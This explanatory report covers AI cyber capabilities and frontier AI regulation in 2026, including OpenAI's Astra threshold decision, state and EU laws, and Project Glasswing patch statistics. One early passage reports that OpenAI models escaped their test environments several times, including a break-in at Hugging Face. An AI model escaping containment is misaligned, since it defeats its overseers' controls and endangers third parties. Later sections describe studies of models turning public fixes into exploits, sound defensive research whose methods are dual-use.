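After a few days of testing, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level of risk in its safety framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models at High or below.

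OpenAI stopped any work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter controls. It isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and monitored every run in which it acted as an agent. The isolation was overdue, because OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The tests had therefore created some of the danger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed.

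Further tests supported the decision. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the tighter controls by 25 days. One correct alarm does not show how often the rule would produce false ones, but in this case a false alarm would only have slowed work for a few weeks.

OpenAI kept the model private only briefly. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that the company planned a broad release in which only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Astra was out by 4 September, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The tests had led OpenAI to add controls and stage access, and those measures were what stood between an attacker and the model's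 abilities.

### How much warning a test gives

Tests protect people only if someone acts on the results. OpenAI announced Astra four weeks before releasing it. If open-weight models again take four to seven months after a release to catch up, they will match Astra between early January and early April 2027. That would give defenders about five to eight months from the announcement. They would have less time if attackers found a way past Astra's safeguards, or if another developer published a comparable model sooner.

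That estimate also assumes that the first developer to reach an ability tests for it, recognises it and announces it. OpenAI did this within days, so R, the time needed to recognise the threat, was very short. A developer that does not test, or keeps a worrying result to itself, uses up part of the warning time before anyone else knows about the threat. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot had published the weights, so the result could not inform the decision to release them.

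Even without that test, defenders could have known that such a model was coming. Tests of Mythos Preview had shown seven months earlier what AI could do, and open-weight models had followed hosted ones often enough to make a repeat likely. A test that finds a dangerous ability therefore remains useful long after the model is out of date, because it shows what the next open-weight models will probably be able to do. But testers have to repeat a test that finds nothing whenever someone improves the model or its tools, or increases its budget.

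## Whether laws and company commitments keep pace

Evaluators can rerun an outdated test within weeks. Lawmakers move more slowly, and they often have to decide before they know what harm a technology will do. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but has little evidence of what to change. By the time it has that evidence, companies and users depend on the technology, so it is hard to change. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in AI as the "evidence dilemma."

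Technology also changes faster than statutes, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". Better evidence would ease Collingridge's dilemma, but it would not speed up a legislature. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than 18 months after the first vote. At the rate AISI estimated, a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about fifteenfold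 in that time.

How much the delay matters depends on what the law requires. A fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power, starts to go out of date as soon as legislators choose it, but a duty to assess and report dangers also covers AI abilities that nobody foresaw.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 was the first of three similar American state laws to take effect. AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

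The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, and how it protects unreleased weights. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. The law does not require any particular safeguard or provide a power to block a release.

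Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents. But the clause on civil penalties covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it if they fail to report.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of SB 53 to a report by a state working group of experts. The law's emphasis on disclosure is a reasonable response to Collingridge's dilemma, since it places little burden on companies and gives legislators evidence for stricter rules later.

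The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, uses the same thresholds but gives developers less time to report incidents. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns and runs them before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew the statement every two years and pay the costs of the office that administers the law.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, borrows many of its core obligations from the other two states' laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It is the only one of the three laws that requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

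The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a stronger power than any in the three state laws.

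| Law | Ordinary deadline for incident reports | Independent audits | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
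| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Not required, but the Commission can evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, ordinary reports go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

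The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, for a first violation in any of the three states. A company that treated compliance purely as a business decision would largely ignore the state fines, though a lawsuit might still hurt its reputation with customers and investors.

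### How a compute threshold ages

A threshold in training compute is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts, and an outsider can often estimate the amount. But the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year.

Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, illustrates the problem. By Moonshot's published figures, it uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from roughly 30 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

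6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴.

That is about 6% of the American threshold and 58% of the European one. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks. The American laws count this stage, but Kimi K2.5 would meet their definition only if the stage used about 16 times as much computing as all the earlier training. Three quarters as much would be enough to meet the European one. GPT-5 may have fallen below the American threshold too, because Epoch speculatively estimates that it used eleven times as much computing, which comes to only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

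The problem gets worse with time. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need

10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/9)

after *t* months. That is 4 × 10²⁵ after one year, 6 × 10²⁴ after three and 10²⁴ after five. A developer could then reproduce the model that the legislators had in mind with 1% of the computing that makes the law apply.

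Some ways of gaining ability do not count toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Someone who downloads a frontier model and strips out its refusals does not become a frontier developer, because the definition requires that person to have used the operations. The definition also excludes the computing used to run a model, although a larger token budget can more than triple the length of the tasks the model completes. A developer that distils a rival's model benefits from computing that the rival paid for.

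A lower threshold alone would not bring foreign developers under control. The state laws define "deploy" broadly enough to include publishing weights for others to modify or copy, and the RAISE Act applies to models deployed in New York, including those developed elsewhere. But to collect a penalty, the attorney general would have to win a civil case against a company that may have no staff or assets in the state, and by then anyone who wanted the weights would have them.

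In SB 53, California's legislature found that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law also requires a yearly review of its definitions, meant to keep them fixed on the most advanced models, so it has what Toner calls a frontier target. If the review works as intended, models that only match last year's dangerous abilities will fall outside the law.

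Legislators can't use a single threshold both to keep up with the frontier and to keep covering a particular dangerous ability. To keep covering the ability, they would have to divide the threshold by about 2.5 every year. The law would soon apply to universities and start-ups, and eventually to individuals with rented chips.

### Other triggers

Revenue is easy to check and identifies companies that can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. A small company can publish a capable model, and because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company may operate for up to a year after passing $500 million before the full duties apply. Counting affiliates' revenue at least stops a large company from moving its models into a small subsidiary to avoid those duties.

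A trigger based on a model's abilities tracks the risk of misuse more closely. The thresholds in companies' own frameworks, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, work this way. But a company can learn whether such a duty applies only after it has trained the model, and only if its tests are good enough. The trigger also gives companies a reason to test less thoroughly. Legislators who chose this trigger would also have to set a minimum standard for testing and keep it up to date.

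A trigger based on risk would also take account of how many people can use a model, how well its safeguards work and whether the public can download it. A company that hosts a model would then have different duties from one that publishes the weights of an equally capable model. This trigger comes closest to measuring the chance of misuse, but it requires the most judgement, and a company could dispute every step.

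The state laws combine several of these criteria. They use compute to determine which models are covered, revenue to determine how much a developer must do, and the developer's own risk assessment to determine which safeguards it promises. The EU is more flexible about which models it covers, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users. It could designate a model like Kimi K2.5. This approach seems the most promising, because a simple numerical test finds most of the relevant models and a regulator can add the ones it misses. It depends on the regulator noticing a model soon after release, or preferably before.

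### Commitments that depend on rivals

A company can change its own commitments much faster than a legislature can change a law, and it can weaken them as easily as strengthen them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Under the framework, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

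The reasoning is that a safeguard mostly obstructs legitimate users once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The clause therefore allows a safeguard to last only as long as the diffusion lag. For example, once Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5, a company with such a clause could argue that its safeguards against cyberattacks that either model could assist no longer achieved much.

The word "comparable" is a weak point because developers can misjudge whether a rival's model is as dangerous as their own. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without safeguards. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them lowers its safeguards in error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The others can then cite a real case of lowered safeguards to justify lowering their own. OpenAI's promise to stay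 more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards each time, but several companies that each stay slightly more protective than the least careful one can still end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

SB 53 is stricter on a related point. It excludes information from "catastrophic risk" if the public can already get it in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion merely because a rival's model gives the same answer. But the law requires a company to follow its own framework, so a company whose framework has a clause about rivals can invoke it without breaking its promise.

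Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed the unilateral pause commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training or releasing a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promised to keep publishing its safety plans and regular reports on risk.

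Critics object that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, and falling behind competitors is the most predictable disadvantage. Every leading developer can also make Anthropic's argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will ever pause.

How much one company's pause would delay misuse depends on the company's lead. If the nearest rival is two months behind, a six-month pause delays a new ability by at most two months, because the rival will release it. The delay is longer if the rival depends on distilling the leader's model, since it has nothing new to copy. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest when several companies are nearly level. It is weaker for a leap such as Mythos Preview, which open-weight developers took seven months to match. If every developer close to the frontier paused, the delay would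 be the full six months, which is a reason to prefer a common rule to separate promises.

State laws do little to stop companies from weakening their commitments. SB 53 lets a developer materially change its published framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public learns of a weaker commitment soon after the company makes it, but the state cannot require the company to keep the old one.

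### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six leading American companies signed a joint commitment with President Donald Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

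1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to some on 3 December with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the board committee's review. The auditors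 have no deadline for finishing their work.

The voluntary accord moves much faster than legislation. The companies are due to hire auditors three months after signing, while Illinois's audits begin about 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. The accord can move this fast because nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A rival can test a company's released models but cannot inspect the company's internal controls, so in practice the auditors would do most of the policing.

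The accord also leaves out developers that matter for preventing misuse. Amazon did not sign, and it published the weights of its Ergo model two months later. Moonshot and Z.ai are not parties either. Among the signatories, the accord weakens the argument that a careful company merely loses ground to its rivals, but each company still writes its own minimum standards. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is too weak to stop a determined attacker.

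The government has other ways to press the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers in October to report incidents. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). In August the White House discussed a voluntary process for vetting frontier models before release but had no plans to publish the terms, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Secrecy may protect sensitive tests, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the process has fallen behind the models.

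The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If legislators do, they can learn from the companies' experience, and it will be harder to argue that the measures are unworkable.

### Rules that can be updated

Legislators can reduce the pacing problem by setting a rule's aim and letting someone else keep the details current. How much power they hand over varies widely.

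Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 53 took almost a year to go from its introduction in January 2025 to taking effect. If an amendment took as long, a threshold that the department found outdated in January 2027 would stay in force for almost a year, longer than the recent diffusion lags of four to seven months.

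New York gives more authority to the office that runs its RAISE Act. The office, part of the state's financial regulator, can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements without a new vote. From 2028 it must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the Act. The statute sets the compute threshold, so the office can ask for better information more easily than it can bring new developers under the law.

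The European Commission can itself change the compute threshold, and the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Even this faster procedure takes about as long as an open-weight developer needs to catch up, not counting drafting time. It is quick enough to keep a law relevant to new models but too slow to respond to a particular release, for which the Commission's power to designate a single model is more useful.

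Delegation has drawbacks. An agency can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one, and companies may find a small office easier to influence than a legislature. Developers also want to know which rules will apply before they begin an expensive training run. SB 53 requires the department to consider this, along with how simple each definition is and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour thresholds based on computing or revenue over ones based on ability.

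Laws can also refer to standards that other bodies maintain. The state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so expected practice can improve without an amendment. California and New York can also accept an equivalent federal system for incident reports in place of their own. Shen and Lim note in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic supported SB 53 early but would prefer a consistent federal approach. A common standard would save companies from following several sets of rules, but any weakness in it would apply everywhere.

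Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's yearly audits check whether a company complies with the law's framework requirements. A finding that staff skipped required tests, or released a model before reviewing the results, remains useful after that model is obsolete. Auditors' conclusions about whether a certain model was safe would soon be out of date, because models change every few months and, at AISI's rate, the length of cyber tasks they can complete grows almost sixfold between one audit and the next.

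### Misuse and accountability

The laws do more to hold companies accountable than to stop attackers. They make it risky for a company to mislead the public about its safety work or to ignore its own framework. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. Regulators can use these tools however capable models become. The laws affect misuse mainly through the promises companies choose to make. If a company promises in its framework to block requests for help with biological weapons, the attorney general can sue when it stops doing so, but a company that promises little faces little legal risk.

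The definitions of harm also cover biology much better than hacking. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts no matter who asks for it, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The hacker in Uren's example directed the models himself, so his attacks would probably fall outside the definition even if they had caused over $1 billion in damage.

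Incident reporting has a similar gap. Under both laws, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the weights of an unreleased model, the diffusion lag would end for everyone they shared it with, but the company would not have to report the theft under that clause until someone was hurt. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The states could adopt the same rule with little added burden, and defenders would then learn when a theft had left them less time to prepare.

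Large developers must also send the states summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These may describe models that nobody outside the company has seen. New York's office can pass them on to other government bodies, which could start preparing before the model's release and so reduce R, the time needed to recognise a threat. Most other defenders will have to wait, because the summaries and incident reports are confidential and the public gets only anonymised annual incident totals. A hospital or power company might therefore not learn of a January 2027 incident until New York's first annual report in 2028, well after open-weight models had caught up with the model involved.

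## Cybersecurity in 2026: what restricted access achieved

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and gave it to defenders first, though no law required this. It did so because, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained in May, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to keep such a model from serious misuse. The following months were a test of whether defenders could use a delay while open-weight models were catching up. Anthropic, its partners and its critics all published figures on what defenders had fixed.

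### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with partners that build or maintain widely used software. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic admitted more partners in June. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged the project with its verification programme for security professionals and created three tiers of access.

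According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 70 days after Glasswing began. GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Researchers at Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

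GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August, and its weights two weeks later. According to Axios, Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The security partners who had the model first got a head start of only two weeks, about as long as maintainers took on average to write a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. At that pace, a maintainer who learned of a flaw on the first day would have had a patch ready just as the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it.

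Defenders therefore had about 143 days between the start of Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and 211 days before Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both periods fit the usual lag of four to seven months.

### What defenders fixed

Mozilla had the clearest success. It fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of its browser, Firefox 150. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, ordinary browsing could trigger 180 of them, another 80 required unusual steps by the victim, and 11 were minor. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, including those found in other ways, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

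However, there were far fewer than 271 ways to break into Firefox. Mozilla rates a flaw as serious if it causes certain kinds of crash, usually without checking whether anyone could exploit it. An attacker generally has to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection, and some of those layers stopped Mythos Preview. Mozilla had earlier changed Firefox's design to block one whole type of attack, and it saw in its logs that the model had tried that type many times without success.

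The clean-up did not find everything either. *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model found 81 more flaws in November and suggested fixes. Even a stronger model would find fewer flaws if few remained, but a lower count could also mean that OpenAI searched less of the code.

Other companies also fixed more flaws than before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

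Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had by then reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

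Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were already overloaded, partly by poor AI-generated bug reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The latest totals come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which tracks flaws that Claude models find in open-source code. These totals cover flaws of every severity, unlike the May figures of 530 and 75.

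| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. There were also delays before flaws were reported. The outside firms had checked the flaws in only 1,862 of the reports, so more than 4,000 confirmed findings had not reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports directly, without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for every finding.

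The number of patches is growing slowly. In early September the dashboard showed 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers patched 208 more vulnerabilities in about eight weeks, or 26 a week. At that rate they would need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

Companies that repair their own code can work much faster because they do not have to wait for an outside firm to check a report or for a volunteer to find time to fix the flaw. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for business customers, companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

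### The dispute over the figures

In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier, 2026). By June he was more critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he complained that "almost none" of the dangerous flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

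Anthropic has a reason to keep details private, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It has partly answered the complaint about trust with a public ledger, which holds a digital fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later reveals a flaw, anyone can check it against the fingerprint. But the ledger covers only open-source software, so outsiders cannot check most of what partners found in their own products.

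Mozilla's experience counts against Schneier's view of the model, though not decisively. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws for Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had for Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, but by then it had also improved the software that directs the models and filters their results. It credits both the new model and the improved software.

The most detailed criticism comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. It also reports 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, while the number of findings rose by nearly 12,000.

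The count of 217 is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, compared the two sets of figures and found that VulnCheck had counted only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. By that count, there had been 208 new fixes since September, so fixing was slow but had not stopped.

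VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of the reports are better founded. Among the flaws that had ratings from both Claude and maintainers in the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic also advertises that 94.2% of findings are real, but that figure covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms have checked. It also includes real flaws that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers do not intend to fix.

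Unchecked reports can be much worse. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided. It blames a scanner that Anthropic launched in October, which sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up for them.

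One project may not be typical, but its error rate gives a rough idea of how much bad reports could distort the totals. If the 3,225 unchecked reports were wrong at the same rate, 19 in 34, about 1,800 of the 5,087 would need no patch. The 629 patches would then cover 19% of the real flaws instead of 12%. Even with this generous correction, maintainers would have left about four in five real flaws unpatched after seven months.

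### The patch gap

Fixing a flaw can put users at risk during the patch gap, the time between the fix becoming visible and users having installed it. An attacker can study the fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack everyone who has not updated.

Exploiting a newly patched flaw used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. The security firm Mandiant examined 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them. Software companies planned their update schedules around these delays.

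In a study for Anthropic, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that delay remains. They gave six Claude models 18 recent security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs inside web pages. For each fix, a model had three attempts to show it had found the underlying flaw and three more to turn the flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview found 14 of the flaws and built attacks on eight. The first attack took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Half the fixes were public for at least 19 days before users could get them. Opus 4.8, the best of the publicly available models, built two attacks with its safeguards switched off.

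The researchers then repeated the test with 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview built eight attacks that each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Even a fast update service takes a week to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a typical fleet of Windows computers, and forces a restart only on day 11.

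These results have limits. The Firefox attacks worked on one component in isolation, without the browser's other defences. The Windows attacks require an intruder who can already run programs on the machine. The researchers also told the models which fix to study. A real attacker would still have to find targets and avoid detection.

In October, Epoch AI removed several of these limits and used an open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving GLM-5.3 a complete Firefox release and only the information that was public on the day of that release. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers first told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then let it choose the flaws and plan the attack. The aim was a web page that would steal a file from any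 visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases published between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work. At that price, attacking a new release every week would cost about $52,000 a year.

The six successes are not independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on the same separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. The researchers also spent more than $100,000 preparing and testing their set-up, and a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser, which GLM-5.3 failed to break into.

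Other models can also help build attacks on Chrome. The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to help build a complete attack in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Google has since fixed the three flaws involved.

### Browsers, volunteer projects and industrial equipment

Defenders finish in time if the time they need to recognise a threat (R) and deploy a defence (D) totals no more than the diffusion lag (L). In 2026, L was between 143 days, when GLM-5.3 became available, and 211 days, when Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Whether defenders met that deadline depended largely on the kind of software they were protecting.

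**Browsers that update themselves.** Mozilla met it easily for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. R was close to zero because Mozilla had the model itself. It shipped most of the fixes within the month. Firefox downloads updates in the background, so users only have to restart it.

Defenders have much less time to deal with new flaws. An open-weight model can now turn a fix into an attack in 12 to 48 hours, so defenders have only that long to get the fix to users. Firefox and Chrome both release updates weekly. If fixes become visible at random times during the week, an attacker who needs 48 hours will finish before the next update for five fixes in seven, and one who needs 12 hours will do so for 13 in 14. With daily updates, the slower attacker would never finish in time, and the faster one would for only half of the fixes. Mozilla could also keep fixes private until it is ready to ship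 them, as Ament and colleagues recommend. That is harder for an open-source project, because its code is public, and AI is also getting better at working out fixes from compiled programs.

**Volunteer-run software.** Most open-source projects missed the deadline. Maintainers had patched 421 flaws by early September, shortly after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and about 629 by the time Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The usual disclosure rules were also too slow. Maintainers have up to 90 days to write a patch, and users then have about 45 more to install it before the details become public. The total of 135 days is only eight fewer than the 143 that defenders had. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 22 May and everyone used the full allowance, the process would end on 4 October, more than a month too late.

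Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This is closer to the speed at which attackers move. But a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to fix flaws, and if Anthropic publishes details before a patch exists, attackers learn of a flaw that nobody can yet repair. The change will help only if maintainers also get more help with writing and testing patches.

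After maintainers patch an open-source component, companies that build it into their own products have to update those products too. Billions of devices use the encryption library wolfSSL. Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in it that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but each device stays exposed until its manufacturer passes on the fix and someone installs it.

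**Old industrial equipment.** Factories, hospitals and utilities often cannot install a patch when it arrives. Xiao and colleagues point out that many industrial control systems and medical devices must run without interruption, accept software only from their manufacturer or allow changes only during scheduled maintenance. Even if a manufacturer had had a patch ready on 7 April, only 39% of plants that shut down once a year for maintenance would have reached their next shutdown within 143 days, and 58% within 211. Both figures would be lower if the manufacturer needed time to write the patch.

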